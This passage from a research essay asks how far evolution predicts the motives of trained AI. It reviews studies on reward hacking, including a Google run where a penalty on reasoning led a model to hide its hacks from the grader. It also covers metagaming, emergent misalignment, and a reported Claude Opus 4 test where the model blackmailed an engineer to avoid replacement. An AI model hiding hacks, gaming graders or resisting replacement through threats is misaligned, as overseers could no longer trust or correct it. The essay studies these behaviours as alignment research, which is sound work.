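The formula for the spread of long beaks among finches also contains *p*(1 − *p*). If the two motives earn the same reward, training has no systematic effect on *p*, but random differences between episodes can still make *p* drift.

Training can therefore change motives as well as actions, as long as the motives lead to different rewards. *Puria's Shortform* (2026) describes a framework in which, when a behaviour is well rewarded, the model gets better at it and the motive behind it grows stronger, at the expense of other motives the model might have acted on. Researchers are starting to measure these effects. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026) introduced a way to calculate which training pressures make a trait more common during RL, and tested it on several models and training set-ups.

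### Whether training on reward creates a desire for reward

In the policy-gradient formula, the reward scales the update, but the model doesn't have to receive it as an input. A model can go through training without representing reward, just as an animal doesn't need any idea of its own fitness.

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) uses this point to reject the assumption that RL will produce systems whose main goal is reward. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. If the task were eating pizza, a reward optimizer would choose the reward over the pizza. Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever thinking led to it, which may have been about pizza rather than reward.

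On this view, it is a mistake to infer that AI will seek reward, since humans evolved under selection for inclusive fitness but didn't come to want it. But an AI might still end up wanting a proxy instead of the goal its developers intended.

Turner later added that the essay concerns policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the world to plan. *when is reward ever the optimization target* mentions the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of RL algorithms. The game-playing program AlphaZero, for example, searches ahead for the moves with the best expected result, so its estimate of the outcome directly guides its choices. People also plan this way, at least for important decisions.

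Language models complicate the distinction. Developers often train them with the kind of method Turner had in mind, but the models can also write out plans, and they learn about tests and graders in pretraining. OpenAI reports that its models increasingly reason about how they might be scored or monitored, which it calls metagaming. It saw the increase in alignment tests, capability tests and games. OpenAI doesn't consider metagaming harmful in itself, and notes that it may be hard to tell whether a model cares about the feedback for its own sake.

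In *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research says he thinks the evidence suggests that current models mostly seek reward or a grader's approval, rather than secretly working toward a lasting goal. He also warns that a model with a long-term goal could behave exactly the same way.

A model that cheats on a test doesn't by itself refute Turner, because the model may have learned a trick that works without coming to want reward. But his argument shows only that RL need not produce a desire for reward. Whether it does depends on which motives the model can have and how much reward each one brings. As with flattery, a grader's mistakes favour the wrong motive, because a model that wants a high score gets more reward from them than one that wants to help.

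Unlike ancestral humans, who had no concept of inclusive fitness, a pretrained model already has the concept of a high score. That knowledge makes it easier to train the model to seek reward, just as knowing what honesty is makes it easier to train the model to value honesty. The comparison with evolution may therefore make reward-seeking look less likely than it is.

### Penalising what a model writes

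In a case Google published in October 2026, training gave credit for exactly what a score measured. During a small training run, a penalty meant to discourage reward hacking accidentally covered the model's written reasoning too. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Terms related to hacking became 61 percent less common in the model's reasoning, but features that suggest hacking became 26 percent more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

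If the number of hacks also rose by 26 percent, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed about the same. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, but it comes from one small run that wasn't part of any released model.

The policy gradient worked as it should. A model could avoid the penalty by not hacking or by not writing about hacking, but it could keep the reward for a successful hack only by not writing about it. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the case as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Selection can produce the same kind of result. If predators remove only the prey they can see, the remaining prey are better hidden, but their numbers don't fall if they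 breed fast enough.

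## Experiments that change the optimizer and keep the task

Google's accidental penalty changed what training scored but not the optimizer. Other researchers have given different optimizers the same task and compared the resulting networks. If the optimizer largely determines what forms inside a network, evolved minds are a poor guide to trained ones even when both face the same problems. Many of the structural differences between natural selection and gradient descent matter less if the task has more influence than the optimizer.

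### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, studied small networks that each draw one picture. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre and outputs the pixel's colour, so running it on every pixel produces the picture. Plotting one neuron's activity at every pixel also gives an image, so a person can see what each part of the network contributes.

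The evolved networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people created pictures by selective breeding. A user saw 15 images and chose one or more as parents. An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT then mutated the networks that generated them, changing weights and occasionally adding neurons or connections, to make the next 15. Users could publish a picture for others to continue from, and nobody set a target. The results included pictures of a skull, a butterfly and an apple.

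For each picture, the comparison had four steps:

1. Rewrite the evolved network in standard layers, without changing what it computes.
2. Build a second network with the same layers and random weights.
3. Train the second network by gradient descent, for 100,000 steps, to reproduce the evolved picture.
4. Compare the neurons of the two networks, and what happens to each picture when one weight changes.

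The two skulls look identical. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network builds the left and right halves separately from irregular patterns, and nothing is symmetric until the output layer. Changing a single weight in the evolved network can widen the skull's mouth or make it wink, while doing so in the trained network distorts the image. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organization "fractured" and "entangled" because it splits one idea into several pieces and mixes unrelated ones.

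Kumar and colleagues also tested whether the trained network's features were just as orderly but spread over combinations of neurons. They plotted the combinations that varied most, and these looked only slightly more orderly than single neurons. When they changed many weights at once in random directions, the evolved picture still changed coherently, while the trained one still broke up. The disorder also appeared in networks with a more conventional type of neuron. But the evidence is mostly visual and covers only three pictures.

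### Separating the optimizer from everything else

Picbreeder differs from ordinary training in much more than its optimizer. It had no fixed target, people chose the parents, and the networks started small and grew. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th steps, long before anything resembled a skull, and every later picture inherited it. Gradient descent optimized directly for the skull, so nothing favored learning symmetry first. People also tend to like symmetrical pictures, so they may have unknowingly selected for tidy networks.

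Other experiments change some of these conditions. In 2011, Woolley and Stanley ran NEAT with Picbreeder images as fixed targets and no human choice. Kumar and colleagues report that the resulting networks had many more neurons and connections than the originals, which hints at the same disorder. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) kept the open-ended breeding but had AI models that can interpret images choose the parents. People bred more varied pictures than the models did, and made bigger changes from one published picture to the next. Human choice therefore seems to affect what the search finds, but the experiment compared only pictures, so it doesn't show whether human choice also makes the networks tidier.

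*Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) kept gradient descent and the fixed target but added a penalty. A second network tries to compress the first network's activity patterns through a very narrow layer, and the first network's loss rises when the compression fails. With this penalty, gradient descent produced networks that draw a butterfly using more symmetrical neurons, though they drew its small body slightly less well. The result varied with the random starting weights, so the penalty can produce this symmetry but doesn't always do so.

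| Experiment | Optimizer | Fixed target? | Who or what selects | Internal organization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picbreeder | NEAT | No | People | Symmetrical, with separate parts |
| Woolley and Stanley | NEAT | Yes | Match to the target | Bloated |
| Kumar and colleagues | Gradient descent | Yes | Match to the target | Fractured |
| Sheppard and colleagues | Gradient descent | Yes | Match to the target, plus a penalty | More regular in successful runs |

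The architecture matters too. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the evolved network's sparse wiring, randomized its other weights and retrained it by gradient descent. This gave partly organized features, many of them symmetrical. They also scored organization by changing each weight slightly and measuring the share of changes after which an AI model still identified the picture as a skull. Networks shrunk by repeatedly removing neurons that duplicated others scored above zero, while networks shrunk to the same size by three standard methods scored zero. The score also peaked at a particular number of layers and fell quickly on either side.

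A fixed target seems to produce disordered networks with either optimizer, and gradient descent can produce more orderly ones when the training setup favours it. This fits the genome-compression experiments, in which a bottleneck produced regularity even though gradient descent did all the training. The original contrast is therefore weak evidence that natural selection and gradient descent build different kinds of minds, and much better evidence that two networks with the same behaviour can differ greatly inside.

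### Evolution strategies against reinforcement learning

Language models allow a cleaner swap of optimizers, because researchers can start from the same pretrained model and keep the same reward. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) compared evolution strategies (ES), which average random changes to the weights according to their scores, with two standard RL methods, PPO and GRPO. GRPO compares each attempt's score with the average score of a group of attempts at the same problem. ES tested only 30 altered copies of the model per round, although the models had up to 8 billion parameters.

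The main task was Countdown, in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 100, 50, 6 and 3 make 950 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. ES did best on all seven models, which came from the Qwen and Llama families. On average it raised accuracy by 36.4 percentage points, compared with 17.9 for PPO and about 21 for GRPO. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, improved from 0.1 to 14.4 percent accuracy with ES, but reached no more than 0.5 percent with RL.

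Qiu and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a reward that measured only how close an answer's length was to that of the shortest correct one. With GRPO, the model sometimes learned to output a few nonsense symbols, which were short enough to score well. A stronger penalty for departing from the original model stopped this. ES had no such penalty, and the researchers saw no reward hacking with it in four runs at each of two settings.

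Qiu and colleagues suggest that ES resists hacking because it improves the average score of a neighbourhood of models. Suppose an exploit scores 1, but only a fifth of slightly altered copies of the model can still perform it, and the rest score 0.3. The neighbourhood then averages 0.44. If a sensible short answer scores 0.9 and the altered copies average 0.85, ES will favour the sensible answer, even though the exploit scores higher. They present this as a hypothesis and have no direct evidence for it yet.

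If the hypothesis is right, ES protects only against fragile exploits. A model that flatters its users would probably still flatter them after small random changes to its weights, so averaging over those changes wouldn't remove the reward for flattery.

### Forgetting and the size of the change

*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) used this version of ES to train two smaller models on Countdown and three sets of maths problems. GRPO did better than ES in seven of the eight comparisons, usually by no more than 3 or 4 points.

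Abdi and colleagues then measured how much a model trained on Countdown forgot. Under ES, its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, eventually fell by about 10 percent from its best level. The decline continued after the first 200 rounds, when the model had already made most of its gain on Countdown. Under GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable. After 500 rounds, ES had moved the weights about 1,000 times as far as GRPO had. ES altered most of the weights, while GRPO left roughly 95 percent of them almost unchanged. The researchers tested forgetting on only one model and one benchmark, so the size of the loss may not be typical.

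Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained a newer model, Qwen3-4B, on Countdown, maths, chemistry questions and reading comprehension. When they trained it on one task at a time, 300 rounds of ES gave the highest accuracy on all four, though its lead over GRPO was only 1.5 to 5.2 points. When they trained it on the four tasks in sequence, ES with 300 rounds per task damaged what the model had learned earlier, but with 100 rounds it was about as stable as GRPO.

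The effects on general abilities were mixed. Over the whole sequence at 100 rounds per task, accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 77.5 to 73.8 percent under ES and rose to 78.3 percent under GRPO. On an instruction-following test, ES gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3.

ES and GRPO changed the weights very differently. After training on Countdown, the ES model was a distance of 87 from its starting point and the GRPO model a distance of 1. GRPO left 88 percent of the weights nearly untouched, compared with 4 percent for ES, and the two changes pointed in almost unrelated directions. Yet models on the straight line between the two solutions had accuracy close to or above what one would expect from the endpoints.

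A random walk explains most of this. If nearly all of the directions in which ES moves have no effect on the score, the random changes in those directions accumulate without any correction. Hoy and colleagues derive the distance:

distance ≈ α × √(d × T / N)

Here α is the step size, *d* the number of parameters, *T* the number of rounds and *N* the number of copies tested per round. With α = 0.00075, about 4 billion parameters and 30 copies, the formula gives 87 after 100 rounds and 173 after all four tasks, or 400 rounds. Both match the measured values. Almost all of the movement is therefore what random drift would produce, and the useful change is a small part of it. The theory also explains how 30 copies per round can be enough for billions of parameters, since the model needs to improve along only a few directions.

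This resembles genetic drift. Both are mostly harmless to the trait under selection but can slowly damage traits that aren't under selection at the time.

### Whether the language-model studies conflict

The studies do disagree on which method learns Countdown better. The table shows accuracy in percent. Where a study tried two GRPO settings, the table shows the better result.

| Study and model | ES | GRPO |
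|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 37.3 | 14.8 |
| Abdi and colleagues, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 53.0 | 56.4 |
| Qiu and colleagues, Llama-3.2-1B | 16.8 | 14.5 |
| Abdi and colleagues, Llama-3.2-1B | 15.2 | 37.6 |
| Hoy and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | 78.6 | 74.5 |

For the Llama model, the two studies' ES scores are within 2 points of each other, but the GRPO score is more than twice as high in the second study. For the smaller Qwen model, the GRPO score is nearly four times as high in the second study. The large advantage that Qiu and colleagues found for ES therefore probably depends a lot on how they ran GRPO, even though they searched for good RL settings for each model. The safest conclusion is that the two methods reach similar accuracy.

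The findings on side effects conflict less than they seem to. Qiu and colleagues found that ES changed the model's outputs less than GRPO did, but they tested the model on the kind of question it was trained on. Hoy and colleagues found the same when they trained and tested on Countdown alone, but not when they tested on other tasks. Training on maths shifted the model's answers to chemistry questions by 0.62 units under ES and 0.01 under GRPO, though such figures varied a lot between runs. The number of training rounds also matters, because drift keeps growing after the score has stopped improving.

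Models with different weights can still use the same mechanisms. If most of the weight change under ES is drift that hardly affects behaviour, the two models may solve Countdown in much the same way. We don't know whether they do, because none of these studies examined individual neurons or features, which Kumar and colleagues did with the skull.

### Grid cells in brains and in trained networks

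The best evidence that different processes can arrive at the same internals comes from navigation. Mammals have grid cells, neurons that each fire at a set of places arranged in a hexagonal lattice. These cells help with path integration, which is tracking one's position from one's own movements. In *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks* (2018), Cueva and Wei trained networks by gradient descent to do path integration, without specifying a grid, and some of the artificial neurons developed grid-like patterns. Banino and colleagues reported something similar that year.

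If this held up, it would support predicting at least some AI traits from evolved ones. A mammal's brain and an artificial network would have reached the same solution because they faced the same problem, despite all their structural differences.

The early resemblance was loose. Many of Cueva and Wei's lattices were square instead of hexagonal, and critics said that Banino and colleagues' units resembled grid cells no more than smoothed random noise does. In 2022, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete trained hundreds of networks on path integration, and most did not develop grid cells, according to the summary in *Grid cells and their potential application in AI* (2022). Grid cells appeared only with particular settings and a particular kind of training target.

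That target was a simulated version of place cells, neurons that fire at a single location. Each simulated cell had a peak of activity surrounded by a trough. This shape puts most of the signal at one spatial scale, so a repeating pattern with that spacing represents it efficiently. A peak without the trough fits real place cells better. On this view, the researchers had unintentionally built the lattice into the target.

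Sorscher and colleagues replied in 2023 with a mathematical analysis showing that path integration does lead to grid cells under certain conditions, such as when neurons can't have negative activity. Schaeffer and colleagues then published two more rebuttals. Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, review the dispute and partly agree with each side. They don't think it matters much that the networks need careful settings, since the brain could have those settings, but they consider the unrealistic place cells a more serious problem.

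They also show that the task affects how the grid patterns of different neurons line up. Networks that only have to represent position efficiently can develop hexagonal patterns, but the patterns of different neurons are rotated relative to one another. Adding path integration aligns them, as in animals. But the task alone isn't enough. The review concludes that grid cells follow from three requirements together: path integration, a precise code for position, and biological limits such as low, non-negative activity.

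Tang, Barron and Bogacz (2024), in *Learning grid cells by predictive coding*, kept the task but replaced backpropagation with predictive coding. A brain probably can't run backpropagation, but predictive coding changes each connection using only signals available nearby. Their networks still developed hexagonal grids, which suggests that the result doesn't depend on exact gradients. The test is less independent than it seems, though, because they used the same disputed type of place cell and proved that their rule approximates a shortened form of backpropagation.

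Recent work suggests that grid cells in standard trained networks look like those in animals but serve a different purpose. In animals, disrupting grid cells while sparing other spatial neurons impairs path integration. The trained networks can still track their position without grid cells, apparently because another group of neurons, which respond in parallel bands, performs the path integration. Dorrell and Whittington write that brains and these networks seem to use "fundamentally different path-integration mechanisms".

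Animals also learn their grid cells after birth, so gradient descent is being compared partly with learning within a lifetime, as Byrnes and Pope would prefer, and only indirectly with natural selection.

### How far this reaches to motives

None of these experiments measured a system's goals. The test with short answers came closest, because the model trained with GRPO earned reward by producing nonsense symbols that didn't serve the purpose of the task. But learning such a trick doesn't show what a model's goals are. The models also had no rivals or lasting partners, so the results don't show whether either optimizer favours dominance or friendship.

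The language-model studies change the optimizer only after pretraining, when gradient descent has already built each model's concepts and habits. ES then adjusts these for a few hundred rounds. If ES and RL produced models with the same motives, the most likely reason would be that both inherited them from pretraining. The skull networks did start from scratch, but they only draw images and have no motives to compare.

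The gap between behaviour and internals carries over best. The skull networks agree on every pixel, so testing their output on those pixels can't distinguish them. They differ when someone changes the weights, as further training does. Similarly, an AI that tells the truth because it values honesty could pass the same tests as one that tells the truth because it expects to be checked. The two would differ mainly off-distribution, or in how they responded to later training. This is a reason to be cautious about good test results whichever optimizer produced the system, and it applies as much to reassuring predictions as to alarming ones.

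The grid cell results suggest that sharing a task may not be enough for a trait to transfer. Trained networks matched the animal's patterns only when training shared its task and several of its constraints, and even then the mechanism differed. Human friendship presumably depended on more conditions than navigation did, and nobody knows all of them. Someone who expects friendship in an AI because humans and the AI both "learned to cooperate" is relying on the task alone, and so is someone who expects a drive for dominance because both "learned to compete".

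Researchers could test proxy desires more directly with existing methods. They could start with one pretrained model and a grader that sometimes rewards flattery over help, then train one copy with RL and another with ES until both earned the same reward. They could then compare the copies in situations where flattery and help lead to different answers. A consistent difference across many runs would show that the optimizer affects which proxy a model acquires. If they found no difference, the optimizer might still matter in pretraining, because both copies would have learned what flattery and help are from the same human text.

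## Human text as a second route for evolved traits

Pretraining on human text gives an AI another way to acquire evolved traits. Evolution shaped people, people wrote about what they wanted and did, and a language model learns to predict their writing. A model could pick up a human trait this way even if gradient descent had nothing in common with natural selection.

When a trait comes from human text, the feature F that explains it is that the training data come from creatures who have the trait. Unlike competition for mates, this F is not part of the optimizing process. None of the four structural differences removes it, so a model can show the trait even if its training never included the pressures that produced it in humans.

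*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives some odd examples from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. When someone asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, its answer referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, running a vending-machine business, told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie.

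### Predicting a drunk without getting drunk

In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a system can learn to predict people's behavior without sharing the traits behind it. They imagine an excellent actress who learns to predict what each drunk in a bar will say. She has to learn about each one individually, just as a language model has to predict particular words in context and not an average. Learning this wouldn't make her drunk. If someone kept adjusting her brain to improve her predictions, the adjustments would keep her sober, since being drunk might make her confuse one person with another. She could later act out what one of them would do and still not feel drunk.

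People sometimes predict others by becoming a little like them, such as by letting themselves feel some anger to guess what an angry friend will do. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that an AI has no humanlike brain to use as a template, so it must build a model of humans from the outside.

Drunkenness is an easy case for this argument because it would make the model's predictions worse. Friendliness or ambition might not make them worse if the model could set the trait aside when predicting somebody else. The argument is stronger against the idea that a pretrained model has one human character of its own, since a model that was always friendly would mispredict villains. But post-training largely removes the need to predict everybody, because developers now reward the answers of one character across conversations.

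In *If AIs are trained on human data*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that human text makes human concepts more prominent in an AI's thinking. They say this doesn't help much, because caring about people in exactly the right way is a narrow target. They also say that anyone who expects deliberate training in humanlike behaviour to make the AI itself resemble the humans it imitates must give an additional argument.

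### The character that post-training selects

Marks and colleagues propose that pretraining teaches a language model to simulate many characters, or personas, because predicting a story or an online discussion requires a model of what the people in it believe and want. In their account, post-training then selects and refines one of these personas, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine what the AI does.

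For predicting conduct, the role being played matters more than whether the actor feels what the character feels. If an actress plays a drunk driver in a real car and stays in the role, the crash is real even if she doesn't feel drunk. A coding agent's outputs are its actions, so if it plays a character who would sabotage a program, it sabotages the program.

Marks and colleagues discuss treating each training example as evidence about the Assistant's character. Suppose a model gives a 99 percent probability to the Assistant being careful and 1 percent to its being malicious. A careful assistant hides a security flaw in one program in 1,000, and a malicious one in every second program. By Bayes' rule, one flawed program raises the probability of malice to 83 percent:

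(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001) = 0.83

If the user had asked for a flawed program to use in a security course, both characters would have supplied it, and the probability would have stayed at 1 percent. A single training step changes a real model much less than this, but the changes from thousands of examples add up.

The two sides disagree most about whether anything besides the persona has goals. On the "shoggoth" view, the underlying model is an alien agent that wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off. On the "operating system" view, the model only runs the simulation, and any goals belong to the character. Marks and colleagues are unsure, but they give two reasons to expect goals to come mostly from the persona. Post-training may mainly draw out abilities the model already has, and gradient descent can more easily reuse a persona than build a new agent. They compare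 this reuse to evolution adapting the same forelimb bones for different purposes in different vertebrates.

Human text may not fully explain an AI's traits. Some game-playing programs learned to pursue goals through reinforcement learning (RL) alone, with no human examples, so training can create an agent from scratch. A comment on *The persona selection model* also cites AI 2027, a fictional forecast in which growing amounts of RL distort the existing persona.

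One experiment counts against the strictest operating-system view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given a conversation in which a user flips a coin to choose between a task the model prefers and one it tends to avoid, and it had to continue the user's words. It wrote the outcome that led to the preferred task 88 percent of the time and the other outcome 1 percent. Across many versions of this test, the pretrained model typically gave the two outcomes about equal odds. Post-training had therefore changed what the model writes outside the Assistant's own lines. The Assistant's traits may carry over to other characters, or the model itself may have acquired preferences.

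### Changing what models read about AI

If a model's persona comes from its training text, changing that text should change how the model behaves. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only the text about AI. One model was trained on ordinary web text. Another was trained on web text from which a blocklist had removed most discussion of AI, including fictional villains such as HAL 9000. Two more were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1 percent of the total, that showed AI systems behaving well (for one model) or badly (for the other) in high-stakes situations.

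Each model then chose between two actions for an AI assistant, one aligned and one misaligned. The misaligned actions included avoiding shutdown and acquiring resources. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices before post-training.

| Text about AI | Scenarios covered by the synthetic documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| Mostly removed | 31 | 22 |
| Ordinary, plus badly behaved AI | 51 | 40 |
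| Ordinary, plus well-behaved AI | 9 | 6 |

Random guessing would give 50 percent, so the model trained on ordinary text only weakly preferred the aligned action. Adding accounts of AI behaving badly changed little, while adding examples of good behaviour had a large effect, even in scenarios they didn't cover. After identical post-training, and with a prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model. Oddly, the model trained on bad examples also did better than the ordinary one, perhaps because post-training can more easily correct behaviour that a model already represents clearly. The researchers trained each version only once, and choosing between two written options is very different from acting.

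In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) added short reflections to about 10 percent of documents, written in the first person as the future assistant and judging the text against a written set of values. In models with 3 billion parameters, adding the reflections from the start reduced risky choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas by about 18 percentage points. Adding them only near the end of pretraining didn't help with these dilemmas. Tice and colleagues, by contrast, found that good examples in the last 1 percent of training worked nearly as well as examples throughout. After post-training, 15 percent of choices were misaligned with the late examples and 13 percent with examples throughout. The studies used different texts and tests, so it isn't clear how early the text has to come.

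Minder and colleagues also removed every post-training example that cited a particular article in the set of values. The model still cited such articles about a fifth as often as it did after full post-training, while a model never trained on the reflections cited none. This is good evidence that something learned in pretraining can remain in the assistant's behaviour without post-training examples of it. But the benefit in the dilemmas appeared only when the post-training examples matched the persona from pretraining.

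Anthropic blames pretraining for misconduct by one of its models. In a 2025 test, Claude Opus 4 learned that an engineer was about to replace it and that he was having an affair. Fortune (2025) reported that the model threatened to reveal the affair in most of these scenarios. Anthropic considered whether its training had accidentally encouraged blackmail, whether the behaviour had carried over from other training, or whether gaps in safety training had let the model fall back on what it learned in pretraining. It now thinks the gaps were largely responsible. In a statement quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company traces the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. Tice and colleagues' results make this plausible, but their model trained on filtered data still chose the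 misaligned action 31 percent of the time, so removing such text probably wouldn't be enough to prevent misaligned behaviour.

These experiments varied the text about AI that models were given, not the text about human ambition or friendship. They show that text can shape a model's behavior, but they don't measure how much of an evolved trait a model acquires from human text.

### Emergent misalignment

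Fine-tuning can also change which character a model plays. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. On selected questions unrelated to coding, 20 percent of its answers were then misaligned, compared with none before. The figure was about 50 percent for the newer GPT-4.1. GPT-4o's misaligned answers included claims that AI should enslave humans and praise for Nazi ideology.

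This effect, called emergent misalignment, largely disappeared when the user in the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code, as the Bayesian example would predict. It also occurred in a pretrained model with no post-training, so it doesn't require an existing assistant character that goes wrong.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the characters responsible for emergent misalignment in four smaller models. They used sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into features that people can often interpret. Fine-tuning on subtly harmful advice strengthened features related to manipulation, sarcasm and "uncensored" personas. Turning up a single feature in a well-behaved model made as many as 62 percent of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35 percent after fine-tuning. One feature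 produced the sentence "One world, one people, all worshipping me". The researchers also searched a million web documents for text that activated the harmful features and found many stories about villains and domination.

But training on those human-written documents didn't reliably produce coherent misalignment. Training on question-and-answer pairs that an AI wrote from the same material produced it in up to 10 percent of one model's answers, compared with 4 percent for pairs based on random documents. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing persona to the assistant role instead of teaching a new one. Researchers would need to pretrain a model without the documents to confirm where the persona came from.

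Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found directions in a model's activity that distinguished reckless speakers from cautious ones. Blocking these directions throughout a harmful fine-tuning run cut misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, while blocking random directions made no difference. However, blocking the persona directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow task it was being fine-tuned on. Adding them to the original model, without any fine-tuning, made up to 45.4 percent of its answers misaligned. The persona structure therefore existed before the harmful training, but it need not have come from human text, because the original model had already gone through post-training.

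Other work also supports this but doesn't settle the cause. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, could predict a model's alignment scores on particular questions from its activity before the narrow training. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful training also makes the model worse at portraying distinct characters, which become cruder.

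The optimizer may explain why the misconduct spreads. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes an argument that gradient descent can find broad misalignment more easily than a narrow version limited to the training task. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) studied the spread in an artificial world of simple tasks, with no natural language, and found that changing the pretraining mix had little effect on its extent. So the effects of narrow training may be able to spread without human text. But the form the misconduct takes can depend on human text, since a model could hardly praise Nazi ideology without having read about it.

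### What text can supply for each trait

**Seeking dominance.** A lone model has no rivals for food or mates, so the usual evolutionary explanation doesn't apply. But its training text is full of conquerors, office politics and machines that seize power, and the features that Vetter and colleagues found suggest that models can play such characters. Zador and LeCun point out that AI never evolved a survival instinct, but a model could still learn this behavior from text. Writers also condemn tyrants, and developers try to select a different character, so a model that can play a tyrant won't necessarily do so by default.

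**Real friendship and honesty.** Even if a small genome helped make people honest, a model can copy honest people without one. Minder and colleagues' models that read reflections from the start ranked truthfulness and justice highest among their values, while the other models ranked learning and creativity highest. But real friendship has to last even when betrayal would be advantageous, and these tests can't show whether the model would stay in character then, so the actress objection is strongest here.

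A model could also deceive people without playing a liar. In an example from Marks and colleagues, the model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or Bob, who knows nothing after 2020. If training rewards the model for denying any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics, it might switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up, which misleads the user even though neither character lies.

**Proxy desires.** A model can write about craving sugar, but it has no tongue or appetite to make it seek sugar. In general, proxy desires depend on what training rewards and could arise without human text. Flattery could come from both human text and training rewards, since people flatter one another in writing and graders sometimes reward it.

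The reasons to expect an AI to learn kindness from human text are also reasons to expect it to learn unwelcome traits such as ambition and spite. A prediction also has to consider which of these traits post-training selects.

### Telling a copied trait from a trained one

A trait copied from text and a trait produced by training pressure may look the same in ordinary use, but they should respond differently to changes in training.

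| Test | If the model copied the trait | If training pressure produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Train without human text but with the same rewards | The trait disappears | The trait remains |
| Change how often the text shows the trait | The trait becomes more or less common | Little changes |
| Change the rewards but keep the text | Little changes, unless the rewards favour another character | The trait changes |
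| Look for details that earn no reward | Human or fictional details appear | Few appear |

Useless details are the easiest to trace to human text. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a sentence about hiding its secret goal, it wrote that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example from stories about runaway AI. Its post-training is very unlikely to have rewarded that, so the detail looks copied from human text. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its decisions seemed to get worse when it did, so the panic also looks copied.

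Training without human text is the cleanest way to test whether a trait comes from that text, and it works for simple traits, such as a game-playing program's habit of keeping its character alive. Friendship and honesty in conversation are much harder to test this way because the model first has to learn a human language. Text written by another AI isn't a safe substitute. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that training a model on number sequences from a misaligned model can make it misaligned too, even after researchers remove numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

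Human text can also speed up the effect of reward by making a motive more likely at the start of training. If one motive consistently earns more reward than another by the same margin, the replicator equation implies that its odds grow by a constant factor each round. If the odds double each round, a motive that human text made likely one time in 1,000 reaches even odds after about 10 rounds, while one that starts at one in a million takes about 20. A trait might therefore be missing after a short run without human text but appear in a longer one, so researchers would need to measure how fast it grows as well as whether it appears.

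## How much the comparison with evolution is asked to prove

Some predictions about AI don't need the comparison with evolution, because a model can pick up ambition or kindness from human text whether or not its training resembles natural selection. People who do rely on the comparison draw conclusions that vary widely in strength. In the table, X is whatever the process favours, such as reproduction or helpful answers.

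| Conclusion | What it needs | Structural differences that matter |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting for X can produce a mind that doesn't want X | One real case | None, unless a difference guarantees that training can't miss |
| Selecting for X will probably produce such a mind | Evidence that the case is typical, and a cause that AI training shares | Mainly learning within a lifetime, the genomic bottleneck and credit assignment |
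| Trained systems will have a particular evolved trait | The cause of that trait, also at work in AI training | Whichever one removes that cause, such as the absence of rivals in the case of dominance |

Much of the disagreement comes from people who defend the first conclusion and then use the second or third.

### A single counterexample

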